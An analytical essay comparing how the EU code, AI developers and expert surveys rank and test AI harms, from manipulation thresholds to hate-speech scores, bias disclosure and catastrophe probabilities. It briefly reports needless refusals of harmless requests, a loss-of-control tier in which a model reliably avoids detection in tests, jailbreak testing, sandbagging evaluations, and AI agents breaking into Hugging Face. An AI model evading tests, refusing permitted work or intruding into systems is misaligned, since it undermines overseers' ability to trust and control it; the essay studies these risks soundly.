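The code also has a second tier of harms. When companies list further risks of their own, they must consider harms including discrimination, threats to privacy, and hateful, radicalising or false content, but they do not have to conclude that any of these is a systemic risk for their model. Hate speech therefore ranks below manipulation in the European scheme, as it does at Google.

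Manipulation qualifies as a systemic risk in Europe partly because the criteria are looser than OpenAI's. A systemic risk must arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The impact can come from harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so it doesn't have to be measured in deaths or financial losses. Speed and irreversibility count only as contributing features in the code, so a slow, repairable harm that OpenAI's framework would exclude can still be systemic.

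For each risk, a company that signs the code commits to gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model after release. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most risks. It also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

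The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but found the wording too vague, especially on elections and civic participation. The complaint is fair, because a developer could read the definition and still not know whether it covers a chatbot that shifts undecided voters by two points.

### A risk with no tiers

OpenAI responded to these rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026, which lists all four European risks. The document probably includes harmful manipulation because of the EU rules, since California's law, which it also addresses, does not cover the manipulation of opinion.

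| Risk in the EU code | OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Three tiers, defined for biological and chemical threats | Biological and chemical: tracked. Nuclear and radiological: Research Category |
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, partly exploratory | Self-improvement: tracked. Related abilities: Research Categories |
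| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Outside the framework |

OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm is for the first three risks. It says its approach to manipulation is exploratory and still in early development, and it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

That explanation is not entirely convincing, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory. The second tier, for instance, describes a model that can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI could have published an equally tentative tier for manipulation, perhaps by adapting its 2023 scale.

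OpenAI's preference for monitoring also fits awkwardly with the code, which lists model testing and monitoring as separate parts of the work on every systemic risk. The missing tiers are hard to reconcile with the signatories' commitment to define a level that a model has not yet reached. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken its commitments, because for European purposes the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, which may contain tests or tiers that outsiders cannot see.

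The definition has also shifted slightly. The EU's version covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions the targeting of important decision-makers. OpenAI's refers only to distorting behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. Monitoring is most likely to catch these cases, because a campaign leaves a pattern across many accounts. A single long conversation that misleads a minister or an employee who audits the model leaves no such pattern. OpenAI's list is open-ended, so it does not rule out such conversations, but it does not mention them.

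### Can anyone write a threshold for manipulation?

Others besides OpenAI have found this difficult. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the EU code, and it uses the same four headings. METR does not present it as an ideal policy. The draft has a concrete tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The tier for chemical and biological weapons covers help to non-experts that could lead to more than 100 deaths.

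For harmful manipulation, METR notes that the developer should define a measurable tier but leaves the space blank. It suggests two persuasion studies as possible tests, and safeguards such as not training a model to covertly influence users' opinions and working with social media platforms to limit politically one-sided uses. It gives example scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and deceptive models, but none for manipulation. METR has no product to sell, so the blank supports the anonymous researcher's view that the problem is partly technical.

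Google DeepMind still keeps its manipulation threshold but calls it exploratory. The two companies seem to agree on how immature the science is but to differ over whether to commit to a threshold before it matures.

Drawing on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a developer could start by setting a threshold at which a model changes opinions more than trained human persuaders do, and require a follow-up months later to see how much of the effect remains. This would be measurable, but slow and expensive because it takes thousands of participants. Connecting the score to a harm would be harder. Biology tests have the same weakness, because answering a question about a virus correctly doesn't cause a pandemic, but developers can at least describe the steps from one to the other. For manipulation, they would have to explain how many conversations, with whom and when, would turn a change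 of opinion into serious damage to a democracy.

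## How are hate speech, bias and other everyday harms tested and reported?

Testing a model for hate speech is far easier than testing it for manipulation. A developer needs a written rule, some conversations designed to make the model break it, and a way to grade the replies. Software does most of the grading, so a developer can run the same kind of test on every new model and monthly update.

### The rule

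The wording of the rule determines what counts as a failure. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its rule on gore covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content. Violent role-play does not break it, and requests for help with an attack fall under a separate rule. In the same card, OpenAI merges hate and harassment into one test because the two overlapped.

Researchers at Virginia Tech, Stanford and several other institutions compared the rules of nine companies in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They read 16 policies line by line, grouped them into 13 sets, and combined them with government rules into a list of 314 kinds of risk. Every set listed harassment, privacy violations, misuse of sensitive data, and crime in general. All but one listed child sexual abuse, sexual content made for money, and the celebration of suffering, a category that includes Holocaust denial.

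Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, explicitly named offensive language. The other companies banned the abuse of people but not rudeness. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI named attempts to deter people from voting. No company named harm to workers, although a White House order on AI had.

Companies have rewritten many of these policies since 2024. Counting mentions is also a poor way to rank harms. Child sexual abuse, for example, ranked below harassment only because Baidu's user agreement didn't mention it. The researchers deliberately excluded safety frameworks, so the comparison covers what companies forbid their customers to do, but not what might stop a company from releasing a model.

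### From conversation to score

Developers then collect the prompts. OpenAI used to publish results on a standard set, until its models were getting nearly everything right. In the *GPT-5* system card, it announced that it would soon stop publishing those results and rely on harder conversations that resemble real use. These conversations are in several languages and run over many turns, so the forbidden request may come only after a long and innocent beginning.

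xAI's method is blunter. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote requests with obvious criminal intent and translated them, which gave it thousands of requests in six languages. It put them to the model plainly, then with a jailbreak in the user's message, and then with a jailbreak in the system message, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before a conversation starts.

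Both companies have a second language model grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read each time. The grader can misapply the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content, though its rules allow translating it. A reporter covering an extremist's speech might make such a request. OpenAI published the low score anyway, with a note.

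Each reply either passes or fails, so a nasty joke and a call for murder lower the score by the same amount.

Developers then compare the new model with its predecessor, but the scores may not be comparable. GPT-5.5's hate score is 1.000 in the July card, compared with 0.868 in April. The older models' scores are unchanged, even though the test now includes harassment, on which those models had scored between 0.706 and 0.810. OpenAI seems to have retested GPT-5.5 and copied the older models' scores from April. If so, the apparent rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is based on two different tests.

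The hate score of GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, changed similarly, from 0.827 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* to 1.000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations keep changing. This makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's models have become less hateful over several years.

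The last check is for needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Developers ask harmless questions on sensitive subjects and count how many the model refuses. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that the model handled 99.78% of harmful requests properly but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. OpenAI plotted both measures for GPT-6 Astra on one chart and found that the model had improved on both.

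### Four rows from a 2026 card

The table below shows some results from OpenAI's July 2026 card. Sol, Terra and Luna are the three GPT-5.6 models, from the most capable to the cheapest. A score of 1.000 means the model passed every conversation.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
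| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Gore | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |

The cases in one row may be much harder than those in another, so the table doesn't show that these models are safer on hate than on child abuse.

Other developers publish less. The table of misuse tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has one overall row for refusals, with a violation rate of 0.00, and no row for hate speech, so readers cannot tell whether the test included any hateful requests. The model's violation rate was much higher, at 0.30, on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent.

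### A billion requests

If a model scores 0.99 on a hate speech test and people send it a billion requests, it would give hateful replies to far fewer than 1% of them, or 10 million, because nearly all real requests are easier than the ones in the test.

OpenAI has a better way to estimate how often its models break its rules in real use. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data, removed GPT-5.5's last reply from each, and had Sol write a new one. A grader then labelled the new replies. From those labels, OpenAI predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment rule.

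| Basis for the estimate | Share of replies that break the rule | Bad replies per billion |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0.99, wrongly applied to ordinary use | 1% | 10,000,000 |
| OpenAI's April estimate for harassment by GPT-5.5 | 0.056% | 560,000 |
| OpenAI's July estimate for harassment by Sol | 0.0086% | 86,000 |

The July figure is less than a sixth of the April one. OpenAI expected Sol to break its content rules about as often as GPT-5.5, and found significant changes only in sexual content and in replies about mental health, so the fall must come mostly from changes in the method, which OpenAI had called experimental in April. When OpenAI checked the newer method against real traffic, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. An error of that size would put the true July figure anywhere from 72,000 to 103,000, and errors tend to be larger for rare kinds of reply.

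Grading is also difficult when failures are so rare, because even a very accurate grader can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 replies in 100,000 break the rule, and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. It would then flag about 15 replies in 100,000, and about 10 of those would be harmless.

Both of OpenAI's estimates are for the model alone. OpenAI's other safeguards would block some of the bad replies, so users should see fewer of them.

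A score of 0.99 shows that the model handles nearly all the hard cases its developer thought to include, and a sudden drop in the score can reveal a fault before release. But even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the hate test has 57 conversations, as an earlier section inferred from the scores, a model that fails one in 20 such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.95^57 ≈ 0.054).

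For these reasons, thezvi cares more about the estimates from real traffic than about the hard test. He does not much mind if someone can trick a model into making a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice.

Counting bad replies doesn't measure the harm they do, though. A user may ask for an insult and then close the window, or may send it to a classmate every day for a month. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety tests published between 2018 and 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few looked at how people interacted with the system or at its wider effects on society. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they were partly reviewing their own field. OpenAI's newer method uses real conversations but still doesn't measure what happens after the reply.

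### Can a bad score delay a release?

None of the cards discussed here mentions a release that was held back because of a poor content score, or gives a minimum score that a model must reach before release. OpenAI still gives no number for its "safety bar".

Several released models scored worse than their predecessors. The gore results in the table are consistent with a test of 65 conversations, of which Luna would have failed 27 and GPT-5.5 would have failed 13. OpenAI acknowledged the drop and released all three models, noting that ChatGPT further limits gore for users it estimates to be under 18. It also predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or by about 200,000 per billion replies. OpenAI judged that this rate was still low and that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk.

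Anthropic has made similar decisions about more serious subjects. In its June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic admits that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve in some areas of child safety. The company dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its website, and left changes to training for later models.

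Such a fix is quick, and some evidence suggests that it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But Anthropic also sells its models to other companies, which write their own prompts. A teenager who talks to Claude through another company's app may not benefit from those instructions.

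OpenAI treats some other tests more strictly. It calls Astra's alignment tests "blocking", a word it does not use for its content tests. Even without a published rule, a developer may have delayed a release to retrain a model that scored badly on hate speech. Outsiders would not know, because a system card describes the finished model.

### What 186 release reports contain

A single card cannot show whether developers in general report everyday harms well. The largest study of this question is by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They then looked for seven subjects:

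- bias, including stereotypes and other harmful associations
- sensitive content, such as hate speech and targeted violence
- unequal performance, where a model works worse for some groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

A report got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. These scores measure how much a developer discloses, so a company could get a 3 for a detailed account of a badly biased model.

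The table gives the averages for seven developers. The last row, which is not in the study, weights the study's quarterly averages by the number of models.

| Developer | Average | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Financial cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
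| Cohere | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| All 186 reports | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

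Google did best of the seven companies, but it averaged little more than a vague mention. Only 15 of the 186 reports covered working conditions. Meta described its environmental impact in more detail than any other topic, while Anthropic did not report its own.

Reuel and colleagues found that outside sources were far more detailed, with an average score of 2.64 compared with 0.77 for developers. The developers' figure is higher than the 0.56 in the table, probably because it includes reports that developers published after release. In the statistical model, the odds of a higher score for detail were roughly 9 to 106 times greater for an outside source, depending on the subject.

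Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sample. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a paper that ignored bias would not have turned up in the search for bias, but they kept a developer's release report even if it covered none of the seven subjects. The papers they kept from their literature search were also all peer-reviewed, and such papers tend to explain their methods. A fairer reading is that outsiders who study bias explain it well, while developers often do not mention it.

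The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models or tests in the study. There is no obvious sign of favouritism. One of the three lead authors works at Hugging Face, whose own models averaged only 0.43.

### The decline

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers have come to report less, especially about the environment and bias. Their quarterly figures give these yearly averages:

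| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environment | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Reporting declined at some individual developers, so the lower average can't be explained only by the many new companies that began releasing models in these years, even if their reports were thin. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

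The trend is somewhat uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, bias rose to 1.09 and sensitive content to 1.36, though only 11 models came out that quarter. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 has about seven pages on political even-handedness, stereotypes and elections, so at least one developer was still reporting on bias after the study ended.

### Why bias gets less attention than hate speech

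Hate speech and bias often appear together in lists of harms, but they need different tests. A grader can usually recognise a hateful sentence, while biased replies may each look reasonable. If a model screens job applications and turns down a qualified woman, its explanation may break no rule, and the bias appears only when someone compares the model's decisions on many similar applications from men and women. A developer must decide which groups to compare, in which task, and how large a difference to accept.

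Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, and several described this difficulty. One thought sensitive content got more attention because people know more about it and can measure it more easily. Another said no tests for bias exist because it depends so much on context. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic ran a standard question-answering test for stereotypes on Opus 5, but one such test cannot cover hiring, lending and medicine.

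The interviewees also gave less technical reasons. One said that companies worry about their reputation and so concentrate on toxic output, which, unlike bias, already has a place in corporate risk management. Another, from a for-profit developer, called bias "not a priority right now" and said the company plays it down in the current political climate. A third said that firms leave out environmental figures because they do not want to look bad.

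The for-profit developer who spoke about bias also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Someone else mentioned legal compliance and wanting to know a product's risks before deciding how much risk to accept.

The ten interviewees are anonymous and mostly from Europe and North America, and Reuel and colleagues do not claim that they speak for the industry. Some of their remarks are about other companies. One said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic test sensitive content very intensively, yet in the published reports OpenAI scored slightly higher on bias than on sensitive content. OpenAI may test more than it publishes, or the interviewee may have been wrong. Still, people inside the industry had little reason to invent an unflattering account of it, and the environmental figures support their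 account, since many developers stopped reporting energy use after showing that they could.

### Who runs the tests

Most of the tests in system cards are the developers' own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, also from ICML 2026, traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. Of the 519 evaluations the researchers could map, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help to evaluate their models. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders pays for much of the rest. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and they could count only the funding that organisations disclose.

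External tests also mainly cover severe risks. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card puts every external evaluation under biology, cybersecurity or sandbagging, and none under hate, self-harm or bias. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint reports by developers and organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but excluded them from their data because the reports dealt with subjects such as biosecurity.

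Developers thus invite outsiders to test for weapons risks before a release, while academics usually study bias afterwards, on their own initiative. However good their work is, it comes too late to affect that release. Academics also lack the information to assess some harms. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer and its suppliers know how much electricity was used to train it or what they paid the people who labelled the data.

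### The developers' reply

Developers can argue that familiar harms need less new research. They have tested for hate speech since the first chatbots, their models now refuse most plainly hateful requests, and another expert panel would probably teach them little. A model that can help with a virus is a newer problem, and developers still have to invent the tests for it.

Developers can also catch misuse after a release. OpenAI, for example, tries to do this by searching for abuse and disrupting it. If a thousand accounts start sending racist messages, the company can close those accounts and adjust its safeguards.

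Searching for abusive accounts after release is a good way to handle hate speech, but it works less well for some of the other harms in the same chapter, so tests before release matter more for those. A recruiter who uses a biased model may have no bad intentions and break no rule, so the search would find nothing. A person who asks about suicide is not an attacker either, and the search may find a bad reply too late to help.

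The claim that the harms are well understood is also only partly true. OpenAI retired its old content tests because models had learned to pass them, but models still fail many of its newer ones. It has added tests of conversations in which no single message reveals a user's intention to harm themselves or others, tests related to teenagers, and tests of what a model does when it can act through other software. Anthropic introduced a longer test on elections for Opus 5. Mental health tests date only from 2025. Developers seem to have decided that much of this work was unfinished. Testing for bias is probably the furthest behind; interviewees complained that good tests for it hardly exist.

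## Do outside experts and incident records rank the harms in the same order?

Outside experts rank weapons and cyberattacks near the top, as developers do. But they rate the concentration of power and the race between AI companies as almost equally severe, and none of the six large developers compared earlier sets a threshold for either. Fraud and faked content stand out in records of actual harm, which suggests yet another order.

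### A survey in three rounds

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts exchange arguments without meeting. Each expert answers alone, then sees how the others answered, reads their anonymous reasons, and may change their own answer. Anonymity makes it harder for experts to sway others by reputation alone.

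The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts gave their ratings and could explain them. In the later rounds they saw the comments, summaries of the comments, and charts of the group's answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 categories come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

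According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to estimate how likely each level was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, four of which appear below in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minor profanity, slurs | Slight irregularities |
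| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or false stories affecting thousands | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation, nationwide disinformation | Authoritarian takeover |
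| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Civil war, or a global breakdown of truth and trust | Global collapse of democracy |

Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers and calculated a mean severity for each risk. An expert who assigned 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points to the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, would produce a mean of 3.5 and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

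The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale's definitions partly determine the ranking before experts rate the harms. The scale defines hate speech that reaches thousands of people as a minor harm, and hate speech can rise to the upper levels only by leading to something else, such as mass radicalisation. Election interference is also minor in the democracy column, but nationwide disinformation is severe in the content column. MIT FutureTech notes that experts were to use the highest level that applied, which would favour a "severe" rating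 for a nationwide disinformation campaign.

The survey's definition of catastrophe also differs from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The survey's threshold is far higher for deaths but possibly lower for financial damage, and political and social collapse also qualify. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

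Even the higher threshold is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because it treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equivalent. That implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators typically value a life saved at more than $10 million. An expert could therefore assign a high chance of catastrophe based on financial losses alone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire such abilities, or do damage that "could kill millions", within five years, but the experts' figures include catastrophes in which nobody dies.

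### The experts' order beside the developers' lists

The first five rows of this table are the experts' top five by mean severity under business as usual. The other rows are not in order. The last column draws on the developers' frameworks described earlier.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation | In developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
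| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Thresholds for AI research, autonomy and loss of control |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No threshold |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Thresholds at most developers |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No threshold |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | No threshold |
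| Misalignment | Outside top five | About 17% | 9% | Threshold at Google; part of loss of control elsewhere |
| Governance failure | Outside top five | About 14% | 5–10% | No threshold |
| Environmental harm | Outside top five | Over 10% | 12% | No threshold |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside top five | Over 10% | 11% | No threshold |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside top five | At least 5% | 5–10% | Threshold for manipulation at Google |
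| Toxic content | Outside top five | At least 5% | 5–10% | No threshold; Cohere names child sexual exploitation |
| Discrimination | Outside top five | At least 5% | 5–10% | No threshold; Cohere and NVIDIA name it |

Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, both under business as usual and with mitigation. Under business as usual, 18 risks reached at least 10%, but only five stayed above 10% with mitigation.

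The top five are practically tied. The first scores only 0.05 higher than the fifth, the difference that would result if each expert moved five of their 100 points up one level. The five differ more in their chance of catastrophe, and on that measure misalignment and governance failure both move ahead of false information.

Mean severity also counts a catastrophe as only one step worse than a severe harm, although the catastrophe might kill a thousand times as many people. A ranking by expected deaths would give catastrophes far more weight. It would probably put weapons and dangerous capabilities well ahead of false information, which would bring it closer to the developers' lists.

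The experts saw false information defined as AI systems misleading people inadvertently, although MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) calls it "sophisticated" false information. The category covers hallucinations, the first item on OpenAI's list for GPT-4. Propaganda and other deliberate campaigns belong to a separate category, disinformation and influence, which also includes surveillance and censorship.

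The experts' comments show why toxic content and discrimination are hard to rank. One expert thought that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, since that would also require something like the collapse of institutions. Another pointed out that toxic content had already led to deaths. On discrimination, one expert gave 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe, reasoning that biased systems might shut whole groups out of jobs, housing or healthcare.

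Another expert doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in five years. If this expert was adding up the losses, they were counting a slow, scattered harm as a catastrophe. OpenAI's criteria would exclude such a harm if people could repair it, and California's law counts only single incidents.

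### Do the matches and gaps mean much?

Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities rank high on both lists, but the categories make this agreement look stronger than it is. "Dangerous capabilities" combines deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI research and self-replication, so it roughly summarizes what the safety frameworks cover. It also overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen would count as both a weapons risk and a dangerous capability.

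These categories are too broad to settle the developers' finer disagreements. Biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons share one category with malware, so the survey cannot show whether OpenAI is right to track biological risks but only watch nuclear ones. The top-rated risk includes persuasion, but experts may have rated it highly because of the other items in its definition, so the rating doesn't necessarily count against OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion.

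None of the six large developers has a threshold category for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, or power centralisation, though all three stay above 10% with mitigation. METR's count of the risks in twelve frameworks does not include them either.

For two of the three harms, developers can fairly answer that a laboratory test cannot show whether a model will put clerks out of work or make its owner too powerful, since both depend on who uses the model and on what terms. Saeri and colleagues accept that safeguards on a model will not solve these problems, which they assign to competition policy, labour protection and other public arrangements.

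Environmental harm is different because developers can measure the electricity and water they use. Those figures would not show whether a model has dangerous abilities, so a capability threshold would be the wrong tool, but a limit on energy use would be possible. Reuel and colleagues found that many developers have instead stopped reporting the figures.

By median rating, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers themselves create the risk from competitive dynamics by racing each other. OpenAI listed this risk in 2023 as "acceleration", but no framework treats it as a reason to hold back a model.

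Mitigation reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and 9 for weapons and cyberattacks. These drops could mean that developers concentrate on the risks they can do most about, or that high probabilities have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations. The proportional drop for power centralisation was nearly as large, at roughly 39% compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities.

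### Who the experts were

Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at universities, so the panel is a reasonably independent check on the developers. It is less representative of experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other panelists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

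General worry among the experts would raise all the numbers but might not change their order. A bigger problem for the ranking is that experts rated only their own subjects, so it partly compares how alarmed different groups of specialists are. The 12% for environmental harm comes from 34 people who named it as a field they knew, and the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks comes from a largely different group of about 84.

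One question avoided this problem. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Even the most commonly chosen risk was picked only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen three at random. Weapons and power remain near the top, but disinformation rises to third. Overreliance on AI is eighth on this question and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may notice some risks outside their own field more easily, or care about things that the severity scale misses. Either way, the case for leaving disinformation off a list of top risks looks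 weaker here than in the severity ratings.

### Are the probabilities too high?

A 5% chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks, even after mitigation, is hard to believe. The answer format may have encouraged high numbers. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the options they are given, and an even spread over five levels would give catastrophe 20%. The two highest ratings, 21.5% and 21.0%, were close to that. The experts gave many other risks much less, so they were not simply guessing, but asking only for the chance of a million deaths might have produced lower numbers.

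Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. They add that their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but by that loose standard 2% would be consistent with 20%. Forecasters in one tournament gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they were estimating the chance of a disaster that kills about 800 million people.

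MIT Sloan warns against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85). If all the categories described the same few disasters, that chance might be little more than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single category.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to reason from current trends and long enough for AI to change considerably. With a longer horizon, the experts might have given higher ranks to slow harms such as unemployment, and perhaps to loss of control. The last round ended in November 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so the same panel might now rate cyberattacks higher.

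Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection in reply to Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If the answer is very little, AI may have become associated with existing dangers without making them worse.

The study does not resolve his point, because both scenarios include AI and neither gives a baseline without it. One of the experts saw the same difficulty in the case of a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, so that some of them miss out on transplants and die. The difficulty is whether the survey should count all those deaths or only the number beyond what the next best test would cause.

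A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what harm the model would add. OpenAI's "net new" criterion is meant to address this by comparing the model with what people could already have done using the tools of 2021. On this point the developers' method is better than the survey's, because a ranking of total harm favours old, widespread problems in which AI now plays some part.

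### What the incident records show

Unlike forecasts, records of past harm don't depend on guesswork. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report published in November, gives the monitor's totals.

| Period | Incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor |
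|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2,700 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 |
| January to August 2026 | More than 4,600 |

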